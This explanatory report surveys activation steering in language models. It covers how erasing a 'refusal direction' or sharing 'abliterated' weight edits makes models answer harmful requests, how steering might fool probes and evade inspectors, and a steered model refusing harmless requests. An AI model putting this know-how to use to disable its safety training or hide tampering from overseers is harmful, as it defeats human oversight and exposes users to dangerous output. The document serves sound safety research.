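# Writing to a language model's activations: the risks of hidden harmful behaviour and weakened safety training

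## What it means to write to a model's activations

A large language model continues text. It takes a passage, computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, adds one of them to the end of the passage, and repeats the calculation. Computing the scores takes billions of arithmetic operations, and the intermediate results are called the model's activations. People who use a chatbot never see them, but someone who runs the model on their own hardware can print them out. They can also overwrite some of them partway through, so that the rest of the calculation uses the altered numbers. Researchers call this kind of editing activation steering, and use it to study how models work and to make a model more formal, more truthful or less flattering without retraining it. It matters for safety because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests also depends on its activations,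 so the same kind of edit can strengthen or weaken that tendency.

### One step of the calculation

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that passes text through a stack of layers with the same structure. Software first splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into pieces. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of possible tokens as 32,000 for Meta's LLaMA models and about 100,000 for GPT-4. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers whose length in LLaMA ranges from 4,096 to 8,192 depending on the model's size.

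This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Leaving out some technical details, each layer then makes two additions:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

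Attn stands for attention, which brings in information from the current position and the ones before it. MLP is a small network that works on one position at a time. Both add their output to the stream, where it stays unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. The same is true of anything a person adds by hand.

In attention, each layer computes a key and a value for every token. It also computes a query for the current position, compares the query with the keys so far, and adds in a blend of the values, weighted towards the best matches. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores and reuses them. When someone steers the model by editing the residual stream at one token, the edit feeds into the keys and values that later layers compute for that token. Every following token can draw on those keys and values, so the edit can keep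 affecting the reply after the person has stopped making it.

At the top of the stack the model multiplies the final vector by a large matrix to get the logits, one score per possible token. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the only possible next tokens are "hot", with a logit of 2, "cold", with 1, and "purple", with −3. Softmax turns these logits into probabilities of about 73%, 27% and 0.5%. The software picks a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the whole model again to get the next one.

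### Where a person can step in

The most familiar place to intervene in a language model is the prompt. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so changing the prompt changes them too, but only in ways that some text can produce.

The logits are the last place to intervene. In the example, adding a bias of 2 to the logit for "cold" swaps the two probabilities, so that "cold" has 73% and "hot" 27%. Adding a bias $b$ to one token's logit multiplies that token's odds against all the others by $e^b$. This control is exact but rather blunt, because a fixed bias raises "cold" at every step of the reply, whatever the subject.

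Between the prompt and the logits lie the activations. The usual way to steer is to add a vector to the residual stream, and Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, write the operation as

$$\tilde{h} = h + m\,v$$

where $h$ is the old activation, $v$ the steering vector and $m$ a number that sets the strength. New activation equals old activation plus strength times vector; there is nothing more to the equation than that. The work goes into finding a useful $v$. For formality, someone might collect pairs of sentences with the same content, one stiff and one chatty, run the model on all of them, average the activations for each kind at some layer, and subtract the chatty average from the stiff one. The difference points from chatty to stiff. Adding it while the model writes a letter should make the letter more formal, and a negative $m$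 should make it more casual. In a toy model with three numbers per token, an activation of (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and a vector of (0.1, 0.4, 0) at strength 2 would give (0.4, −0.2, 0.5). Strength has a ceiling in practice: push too far along any direction and the model's output degenerates.

The usual explanation for why such crude arithmetic works is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept such as sentiment or style as a direction in the space of activations. In their survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) judge the evidence much stronger for the weak version of the hypothesis (some concepts are directions) than for the strong one (all of them are). They also discuss superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. If that is right, directions must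 overlap, and a push towards one trait will tend to shift others unintentionally. Much of the safety concern about steering stems from this overlap.

Plug-and-play generation nudged activations to keep text on a topic in 2019, before today's chat assistants, but the field took its present shape around 2023, when *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) divided it into reading and control. Reading means recording the activations and inferring something from them. For instance, a probe is a small classifier that uses activations to estimate whether the text is formal, or whether a request is harmful. It doesn't change the model's output. Control means writing to the activations, that is, changing them so that the output changes. A successful probe shows that information about formality is present in the activations, but only a successful edit shows that the rest of the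 network uses it. Defenders mostly want to read activations, although some defences also write to them.

The last place to intervene is in the weights, the fixed numbers that training produces and the model uses in every calculation. Fine-tuning (further training) and direct editing both change them. A steering vector applied while the model runs leaves the weights alone, so the original behaviour returns when the extra line of code is switched off. A weight edit is saved in the model file, so everyone who downloads the edited copy gets the altered behaviour without running special software. Arditi and colleagues proved that a certain run-time change, which erases one direction from the activations throughout the model, has an exact equivalent as an edit of the weights. Choosing one form over the other therefore makes little difference to the model's behaviour, but it greatly affects who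 could discover the intervention.

### Safety training and the refusal direction

Pretraining teaches a model only to continue text, so the model may continue a dangerous request as readily as a harmless one. In safety training, which comes afterwards, developers train the model on examples of acceptable replies, or reward the replies that raters prefer, until it refuses harmful requests and otherwise behaves acceptably. Li and colleagues describe refusal as the main instrument of this training, and cite earlier work for the claim that the training suppresses a model's unsafe abilities without erasing them. If so, someone who switches refusal off does not have to teach the model anything, because it still has the knowledge from pretraining.

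Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They compared activations on harmful and harmless requests, and in each model they found a single direction that largely governed refusal. When they erased this direction from the activations, the models answered harmful requests they would normally refuse. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests; Gemma 7B, for example, wouldn't list three health benefits of yoga, saying the information could be dangerous. The researchers concluded that current safety training is brittle. Erasing the direction left most other abilities nearly intact, but Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that erasing such a direction from Gemma 2 9B lowered its score on TruthfulQA,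 a test built around common misconceptions, from 61.1 to 52.8.

Studies of this kind usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. Another language model generally judges which answers are unsafe. Li and colleagues had theirs sort each reply as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. The third label is useful because a model may produce gibberish if its activations are changed too much. Gibberish contains neither a refusal nor usable harmful content, but a method that only searches for phrases like "I'm sorry" would count it as a successful attack. Rates also depend heavily on the test conditions. For one small model with the refusal direction removed, Arditi and colleagues obtained 23% under one set of conditions and 80% under another. Comparing rates across papers is therefore risky unless the model, requests, judge and conditions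 all match.

Later work found more than one direction that controls refusal, despite the word "single" in the 2024 title. Wollschläger and colleagues trained directions to control refusal, whereas the earlier work had computed them from averages. They found cones, which are regions of activation space, several dimensions wide, in which every direction changes refusal. They also found independent directions, where intervening on one leaves the other's representation unchanged. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represented whether a request is harmful at one point in the input and whether they would refuse it at a later point. In one specially designed task, steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects. A model can thus represent a request as harmful and still comply, which is encouraging for efforts to catch harmful requests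 with a probe.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly explain how both pictures can be true. They computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering safety refusals as well as, for example, replies to incomplete questions or to tasks that the model cannot do. The directions were distinct. Most pairs had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, with refusals of harmful and innocent requests rising together. The choice of direction changed how the model refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for more detail. Erasing the safety direction had a less uniform effect. Safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined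 roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the categories unrelated to safety.

Pushing activations along one direction is therefore still enough to change refusal a great deal, as the 2024 result showed. But that result was too simple as a description of how models represent refusal, and a defence that guards only one direction leaves others unprotected.

### Who can reach what

Only some people have the access needed to do any of this. The table lists the usual levels of access, from narrowest to widest.

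| Access | What it allows | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Writing prompts and reading replies | Anyone with a chatbot; most outside evaluators |
| Token probabilities or logit bias | Seeing some of the model's probabilities, or shifting the scores of chosen tokens | Software developers who pay for access, on some models |
| Steering controls run by the provider | Changing activations within limits that the provider sets | Customers of the rare services that offer it |
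| Full weights | Reading and changing everything | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads it |

The second level has been shrinking. Carlini and colleagues showed that the combination of token probabilities and a logit bias let an outsider reconstruct the final matrix of two older OpenAI models for under $20, and OpenAI and Google both tightened their interfaces in response. As of November 2026 a logit bias still appears in OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for developers. It accepts values from −100 to 100, enough at the extremes to ban a token or force it, though the page warns that support for its options differs by model. Token probabilities have fared worse. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must drop them whenever the model reasons before answering, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning turned off. (The same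 guide advertises "mid-turn steering", which has nothing to do with activations. It means sending the model new instructions while it works.)

Steering controls run by a provider have been even rarer. Goodfire launched Ember, which it called the first hosted interface of its type, to let customers adjust the internal features of models such as Llama 3.3 70B. In *Our Approach to Safety*, Goodfire described guarding against misuse by removing features associated with harmful content and filtering inputs and outputs. Safety researchers could apply for access to the removed features. Goodfire had deprecated its demonstration interface and API by February 2026, according to a notice on its *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*. Customers of the big closed models have no comparable controls. The blogger Sean Goedecke observed in 2026 that only OpenAI could find or offer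 steering vectors for GPT-5.5, and that until very recently no open model was strong enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Independent evaluators usually have the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes text-only access as typical of most current third-party evaluations, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that these evaluators often have days when they would need weeks. Writers distinguish black-box, grey-box and white-box access, but they do not all mean the same thing by "grey-box". For Charnock and colleagues, a grey-box evaluator may see some activations or token probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, the prompts and the records of what an AI agent did, but nothing from inside the model,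 so only the first of these could run a probe.

### Easier to get round, and harder to notice

Two separate worries attach to activation steering, and it helps to keep them apart.

One risk is that writing to activations makes safety training easier to get round. It has been clear since 2024 that steering can weaken refusal, so the dispute is over whether it makes this easier than other methods do. A person with text-only access cannot steer, so the technique doesn't help them. A person with the full weights can steer, but can also fine-tune the model, rewrite the prompt or alter the logits. Arditi and colleagues argued that their weight edit was simpler than fine-tuning because it needed neither further training nor examples of harmful answers. That argument is about resources and convenience. Only a head-to-head test with the same model, requests and judge can settle whether activation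 changes also get more out of a model than the alternatives do. An operator who steers for an innocent purpose, such as a warmer tone, may also weaken refusal by accident. This is a different kind of case, because no attacker is involved and ease hardly matters.

The other worry is that activation changes make harmful behaviour harder to notice. Whether they do depends on who is looking. Users see only text, so if a company steers the model that it serves, the reply may not reveal the steering vector. But a hidden system prompt is just as invisible to users, so activation changes are not unique in this respect. The provider runs the hardware and can log everything, unless the user has downloaded the weights. In that case the original developer sees nothing, whatever method the user picks. A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, measures only the behaviour that its questions bring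 out. It will miss a change that somebody makes after the test, and it will probably miss a backdoor, which stays dormant until a particular trigger appears.

Whether an inspector can detect a change by examining the weights depends on how the change was made. A vector applied at run time leaves the weight file identical to the original, so the inspector would have to examine the software that runs the model. An inspector who has the original file can immediately detect an edit to the weights by comparing the two files. The "abliterated" models that people share online, with refusal suppressed, are edited in this way. Few investigators have both the weights and the running system. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a company that deploys somebody else's model typically has the logs and configuration but not the weights, and a regulator who arrives after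 an incident may have only inputs and outputs until the owner cooperates.

Another question is whether a model's own output shows that its activations have been changed, for instance when someone asks it whether its behaviour is normal. This matters because developers increasingly rely on a model's written reasoning to spot trouble. Probes have a related weakness, because they read the same numbers that steering overwrites. A person who can write to the activations may therefore also be able to change what a probe detects.

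## What theory says about activation changes and output changes

A steering vector can affect a reply only by changing the next-token probabilities, because the software picks each token from those probabilities alone. Anyone who could set the logits freely at every step could therefore produce any reply that steering can, without changing the activations. This doesn't establish which method is easier to use or which is easier to detect.

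### Steering reaches no new text

Suppose the original model gives token $t$ the logit $z_t$ and the probability $p(t)$. Steering replaces $p(t)$ with some other probability $p'(t)$ while the weights stay as they are, which is how Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, define a steered model. By the softmax formula, $\log p(t) = z_t - \log Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all tokens. Now add $\log p'(t) - \log p(t)$ to each of the original logits:

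$$z_t + \log p'(t) - \log p(t) = \log p'(t) + \log Z$$

The term $\log Z$ is the same for every token, and adding the same constant to all the logits doesn't change the softmax output, so the result is exactly $p'$. Repeating the correction at every step gives whole replies the same probabilities as steering does, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

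The same reasoning applies to methods other than steering. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) treats fine-tuning the same way, describing any fine-tuned model as the original model's log-probabilities plus a "behavior delta". In a sense, even the unmodified model can produce any text, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. In practice, the important questions are how likely a change makes a given text and what trade-offs it involves.

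However, the logit correction changes with every context, and the obvious way to compute it is to run the steered model, which defeats the purpose. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a reply of 300 tokens, the correction consists of 30 million numbers, and nobody can write them down in advance because they depend on the reply so far. A steering vector for a model with 4,096 numbers per token has only 4,096 entries and can stay the same throughout. The person steering the model specifies a direction, and the remaining layers turn it into different logit changes in each context.

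Some approximations need less computation. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) describes running two small models beside a large one, a tuned version and an untuned version, and adding the difference between their logits to the large model's. With a pair of 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, this closed 91% of the average gap between the untuned 13-billion-parameter model and its chat version, and 88% of the gap at 70 billion parameters. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) extends the method to large and small models from different families. Changing logits can therefore carry over something as complicated as instruction training. But this method requires two extra models at every step and access to the logits of the whole vocabulary, far more than adding a bias to a few tokens requires. The head-to-head experiments compare how much changing activations and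 changing logits achieve in practice.

### A model with three tokens

A very small model shows how changing activations differs from changing outputs. Its vocabulary is "rocket", "orbit" and "potato", and its output matrix holds their vectors, which are (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1) respectively. A token's logit is the dot product of its vector with the hidden state, which here means the vector that leaves the last layer. If the hidden state is (1, 2), the logits are 1, 1.2 and 2, so "potato" is the most likely token. To make the model talk more about rockets, someone could add 2 to the logit for "rocket" or add (2, 0) to the hidden state.

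| | rocket | orbit | potato |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 added to the logit for "rocket" | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| (2, 0) added to the hidden state | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.17 |

The logit bias raises only "rocket" and takes probability from both other words, so the probability of "orbit" falls by more than half even though it belongs to the same subject. The hidden-state change promotes something more like a topic. It raises "orbit" too, because the vectors for "orbit" and "rocket" point in mostly the same direction.

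Adding 2 to the logit for "rocket", 1.6 to the logit for "orbit" and nothing to the logit for "potato" reproduces the last row. In general, if $W$ is the output matrix, $h$ the hidden state and $v$ the added vector, then $W(h+v) = Wh + Wv$. A change at the very top of the model is therefore a logit change that happens to shift the logits of related words by similar amounts.

A change to the hidden state cannot copy every change to the logits. The vector for "orbit" is 0.8 of the "rocket" vector plus 0.2 of the "potato" vector, so its logit must always be the same blend of their logits. After the logit bias, that blend would be 2.8 but the logit for "orbit" is still 1.2, so no hidden state gives the probabilities in the middle row. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta prove in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) that, in general, the logits of a model with $d$ numbers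 in its hidden state lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, however large the vocabulary. They estimated $d$ at about 4,096 for OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, which had roughly 100,000 tokens. At any single step, then, free control of the logits is more powerful than free control of the hidden state.

Real models rescale the final vector to a standard length before multiplying it by the output matrix, so the effect of a change made just before the rescaling depends slightly on the context.

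### Why an earlier change behaves differently

The simple sum no longer holds for edits at earlier layers, because every later layer processes the altered vector and those layers are not linear. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors to improve a model's mathematics, one layer at a time, with everything else frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector worked much like swapping in a token, mostly making the model open with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, recovered about three quarters of the gain. Vectors at the earlier layers caused similar average shifts at the top of the model, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 to one another, while the last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of around 0.21 to the rest.

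A change to the logits affects later steps only through the token the software picks, whereas an edit at a lower layer also persists in the stored keys and values. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, edited the keys and values directly, on the grounds that the past affects future predictions only through them. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only a short span of tokens, starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, steering even a single token often kept much of the control that continuous steering gave, and did less damage to the model's other abilities. In some tests, the edit still affected the format of a final answer that came after a stretch of reasoning.

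### The argument from untrained states

The best theoretical reason to expect trouble from steering is that it can produce activations that no text would. Ordinary safety training only involves activations that come from text, so the model's refusals may not carry over to activations outside that set.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove the middle step in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. A model accepts only finitely many prompts, so prompts produce only finitely many points in a continuous space of activations, and adding a steering vector to one of these points is very unlikely to give another. The proof treats the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals its own Taylor series around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only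 on a set of weights with probability zero. Finding one choice of weights that gives a non-zero distance rules out the first case and completes the proof. The result covers steering vectors computed in the usual way, as a difference of averages. Even if someone designs a vector to match another prompt's activation exactly, the two activations almost surely differ at the next token.

This proves less than it seems to, because even a change of one part in a billion would produce activations that no prompt produces, and nobody would expect so small a change to affect refusal. The distance between steered activations and those a prompt can produce matters more, but Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness to future work. Their experiments, on three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, are suggestive. An algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations succeeded on ordinary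 activations and failed at the first token on steered ones. When they made it choose the nearest tokens anyway, it usually recovered the original prompt, which the model refused without steering. The steered activations were still closest to those of the original prompt, though no rewording reproduced them.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured the size of such displacements on two harmless tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. They compared each steering vector with the natural change, the difference in activations between a prompt with correct examples and one with scrambled examples. The vectors that worked were 77 times the size of the natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times in a Llama model. When shrunk to natural size, they did almost nothing. This supports the idea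 that effective steering moves activations outside their usual range, but the evidence comes from one task and one layer per model, which the researchers chose because steering worked well there.

The same paper contains a counterexample. Shih and colleagues trained models to track a changing state in writing, then edited the activations that represented the current state. The models applied the next step to the edited value in 80% of cases on one version of the task and 91% on another. So some edits write a value that the model then uses normally.

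### Safety training works mostly on the first few tokens

A separate weakness concerns where in the reply safety training has its effect. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, took 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and compared chat models with their untrained originals, token by token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

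$$D(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_t p'(t)\,\log\frac{p'(t)}{p(t)}$$

which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The refusals themselves were formulaic: Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. The original Llama 2 model, with no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to between 2% and 16% when the researchers started its reply with a stock refusal phrase. Once a refusal is under way, pretraining is enough to finish it.

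Qi and colleagues attribute the weaker effect of safety training on later tokens to the training data. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin to comply and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. The slope of $\log p(t)$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1 - p(t)$, so a token that the model already predicts with 99% confidence provides very little training signal, and the later words of a refusal are easy to predict. But the probabilities that the paper treats as high in ordinary prose are only around 0.5, which would only halve the signal. The theory therefore fits a gradual fading of the training effect better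 than a sharp cut-off.

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes this pattern as the norm in current models. It also presents a method that trains the model to assess a request before committing to an answer. With this method, the divergence is spread over the assessment and peaks near the decision. The concentration therefore results from how developers train models, and they can change it. It also doesn't describe the whole model, because the internal signal that a reply is harmful grows stronger as the reply goes on, according to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025). That signal is readable mainly at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn.

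This finding applies to output changes as well as activation changes, so it differs from the argument from untrained states, though the two are sometimes confused. If refusal depends on the opening words, anything that changes those words weakens it, and both logit changes and steering vectors can do that. (Xiong and colleagues report that even harmless steering shifts these early tokens.) Deeper safety training, which also covers later parts of the reply, would help against both. Lyu and colleagues doubt that depth alone is enough, because a model's tendency to continue what has been started operates at every position in the reply.

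### What would make the argument fail

A behaviour can persist in activation states that training never produced, because networks generalise. A steered model, for example, still writes grammatical sentences in such states. The argument from untrained states therefore works only if refusal generalises to them less well than fluency does. That may be true, particularly when the vector targets the direction that refusal depends on, but the proof about prompts is not evidence either way.

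The argument would also fail if the rest of the network responds to a steered state much as it would to a suitable prompt. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes roughly this view. Its model treats both steering and examples in the prompt as ways of changing how strongly the network believes that some concept $c$ applies and not a rival $c'$. For an activation $v$, a concept direction $d$ and strength $m$,

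$$\log \frac{p(c \mid v + m\,d)}{p(c' \mid v + m\,d)} = \log \frac{p(c \mid v)}{p(c' \mid v)} + a\,m$$

where $a$ is a constant. Steering then does to the odds of a concept what a logit bias does to the odds of a word. The derivation assumes that concepts are directions and that the directions are nearly at right angles, which is doubtful where they overlap. Zhu and Zhu give partial support from another side: under certain conditions, shifting one existing token can give an attention head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would. Their result holds for one layer with the surrounding activations fixed, so it does not contradict the proof that whole steered states have no prompt behind them. Against the belief account, Mishra and colleagues found that prompts with enough examples to weaken refusal moved the activations further from the steered ones.

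If robustness to bad prompts and robustness to internal changes are largely the same property, training against bad prompts should protect against internal changes too. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports 11 attacks on 65 models, some through the prompt and some by altering the model. Three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in success, so the attacks had much in common. However, similar methods still tended to cluster together. The attacks also aimed to recover biology knowledge that developers had tried to remove, which is a different task from overcoming refusal.

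Developers could also remove the premise by training on altered activations, as in latent adversarial training. Mishra and colleagues tested one such model, a version of Llama 3 8B. It complied with none of 572 harmful prompts without steering and 91% with steering, compared with 99% for the ordinary version with steering. They scored replies by matching phrases, so some of the replies counted as compliant may be gibberish. Even so, the training had covered some altered activations but not those produced by this steering.

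### What steering does not get round

A model has to output dangerous instructions as tokens before anyone can use them. An output filter receives the same words whether a steering vector, a logit bias or a clever prompt produced them, although filters have flaws too.

An inspector who holds the original model can also run it on the same text. If the recorded probabilities differ from the original model's, something has changed. In the three-token model, the KL divergence from the original is about 0.33 for the hidden-state change and 0.47 for the logit bias, compared with zero for an untouched model. Without the recorded probabilities, the inspector has only the text, and evidence builds up slowly. If every step looked like this one, ten tokens from the steered model would typically favour steering by about 27 to 1, but only for an inspector who knew which steered model to suspect. Researchers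 already make similar comparisons for other purposes. Dathathri and colleagues penalised divergence from the unmodified model to keep their text fluent. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scored steered replies by their probability under the unsteered model.

However, the inspector cannot tell from a difference in the probabilities alone what caused it, because a hidden system prompt changes them too. The inspector would need the full prompt to rule that out.

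Theory suggests that activation changes are harder to recognise than output changes in one respect. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) shows that the final rescaling and the output matrix confine a model's logits to the surface of a high-dimensional ellipse, which differs from model to model. Adding a bias to one token's logit would generally move the outputs off that surface. Steering at an earlier layer doesn't change the rescaling or the output matrix, so the outputs should stay on the surface. This follows from the geometry but was not tested on steered models in the study. Checking whether outputs lie on the ellipse requires the output layer's parameters and log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which outside users of a closed model seldom get. A logit correction that reproduced the effect of steering exactly would also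 pass the check, because the probabilities would be identical.

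## Experiments comparing activation changes with output reweighting, prompts and fine-tuning

Changing logits could in principle produce any reply that steering can, so it is more useful to compare how much each method achieves in practice and what its drawbacks are. The first tests, in 2019, used harmless writing tasks, such as keeping a text about space, and changing activations worked much better than reweighting outputs. By 2021, better output methods had overturned that result. Later studies compared steering with prompts and fine-tuning on models with safety training. Steering did somewhat better in these studies, though the comparisons were uneven.

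### How Plug and Play Language Models work

Dathathri and colleagues wanted to control the topic and tone of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, without retraining it. They used a version with 345 million parameters, which had no safety training and simply continued whatever text it received. Their method, PPLM for short, combines GPT-2 with a much smaller attribute model. GPT-2 supplies $p(x)$, the probability of a text $x$. The attribute model supplies $p(a \mid x)$, the probability that the text has some attribute $a$, such as a positive tone. By Bayes' rule,

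$$p(x \mid a) \propto p(x)\,p(a \mid x)$$

so the texts to aim for are those that GPT-2 finds likely and that also have the attribute. Nobody can score every possible text to find them. PPLM approximates the answer by adjusting GPT-2's activations a little before each new token.

The attribute model is a list of words for a topic and a classifier for sentiment. The list for space has 18 words, including "planet", "orbit" and "comet", and $p(a \mid x)$ is the total probability that GPT-2 gives to those words as the next token. The sentiment classifier has a single layer and roughly 1,000 parameters per attribute, and Dathathri and colleagues trained it on labelled film reviews. It takes GPT-2's own activations as input, so it is a probe. PPLM in effect turns this probe into a steering tool by finding a change to the activations that would raise the probe's score.

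At each position in the text, the procedure runs as follows:

1. GPT-2 processes the text so far, and the attribute model computes $\log p(a \mid x)$.
2. The software computes the gradient of this number with respect to the stored keys and values, which Dathathri and colleagues call the history $H_t$. The gradient is the direction of change that raises the score fastest.
3. The software moves the history a small step in that direction. It repeats the calculation and the step between 3 and 10 times.
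4. GPT-2 runs again with the altered history, which gives new next-token probabilities, and the software samples a token from them.

Let $D$ be the total change to the history so far, starting from zero, and let $G$ be the gradient of $\log p(a \mid H_t + D)$ with respect to $D$. Each step is then

$$D \leftarrow D + \alpha\,\frac{G}{\lVert G \rVert^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $\gamma$ controls how much the gradient's length matters. When $\gamma$ is 1, the denominator cancels the gradient's length and only its direction matters. If the steps raise the combined probability of the 18 space words from 2% to 10%, $\log p(a \mid x)$ goes from about −3.9 to −2.3. Sentiment needs an extra technique because the classifier uses a next token that GPT-2 has not yet chosen, and a gradient cannot pass through a random choice. PPLM therefore feeds in a blend of all possible next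 tokens, weighted by probability.

Left alone, this process soon finds activations that please the attribute model and ruin the text. At the highest setting that Dathathri and colleagues show, a passage about potatoes on the topic of science turns into the word "experiment" over and over. PPLM has two measures against this. The first is a penalty in the update itself: the software also pushes $D$ towards a low KL divergence between the modified and unmodified next-token probabilities. The second comes after the update. If $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $\tilde{p}(t)$ the modified one, the software samples from

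$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\tilde{p}(t)^{g}\,p(t)^{1-g}$$

where $\beta$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $g$ is usually between 0.8 and 0.95. With $g$ at 0.9, a token that the update has lifted from 0.01% to 10% drops back to about 5% before the rescaling by $\beta$, while a token at 10% in both versions stays at 10%. The unmodified model thus keeps a partial veto over words it considers absurd.

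The last stage of sampling matters a good deal. The software draws each token from the ten most likely and writes several complete texts. It then discards the repetitive texts and keeps those that the attribute model scores highest.

PPLM combines activation changes with two other methods. Its mixing formula takes a weighted average of log-probabilities, which changes the output, and choosing the best of several texts doesn't alter the model at all. A modern steering vector is computed once and then added unchanged at every token, whereas PPLM computes a new change for each token, which makes it very slow.

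### The comparison with weighted decoding

Weighted decoding changes only the output probabilities. For topics, Dathathri and colleagues multiplied the probability of every word on the topic's word list by 11 and rescaled, which is the same as adding about 2.4 to those words' logits. For sentiment, they multiplied each candidate token's probability by the attribute model's estimate of how likely the text was to have the right tone with that token added.

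Three human raters judged each pair of texts from PPLM and weighted decoding, without knowing which method had produced which. They rated 47.8% of PPLM's texts as on topic, against 35.7% for weighted decoding. In the sentiment test, the figures were 61.1% and 18.9%. PPLM's texts also scored slightly higher for fluency in both tests. Dathathri and colleagues concluded that shifting meaning inside the model works better than reweighting its output. They explained that weighted decoding raises the probability of only the listed words, whereas a change to the activations also raises that of related words. In one of PPLM's science texts, "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first word on the list, "laws".

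That explanation fits the three-token model, where changing the hidden state lifted "orbit" along with "rocket". But it may not account for the full size of the gap, because PPLM's texts were the best of several attempts. Dathathri and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, and the results for topic and sentiment differed considerably.

| Share of texts that raters found to have the attribute | Topic | Sentiment |
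|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2, one text | 11.1% | 19.3% |
| Unmodified GPT-2, best of several | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Changed activations, one text | 46.9% | 39.6% |
| Changed activations, best of several | 51.7% | 73.7% |

For topics, nearly all of the improvement came from the activation change. For sentiment, generating several texts with unmodified GPT-2 and picking the most positive worked just as well, although an automatic sentiment classifier put the activation change slightly ahead, at 64.4% against 62.2%. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but comparing this full method with a single attempt at weighted decoding overstates what the activation change contributes, because the full method also picks from several texts. With only one text generated, the activation change still scored 39.6%, about twice weighted decoding's 18.9%, though the two figures come from separate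 rounds of rating.

Weighted decoding scored 18.9% on sentiment, no better than GPT-2 with no control, so this implementation seems to have had no effect on tone. Dathathri and colleagues call it a weak baseline in their appendix. It did work on topics, where it beat PPLM on two of the seven. Raters found 33.3% of its military texts on topic, against 27.2% for PPLM, and 63.3% of its legal texts, against 40.6%.

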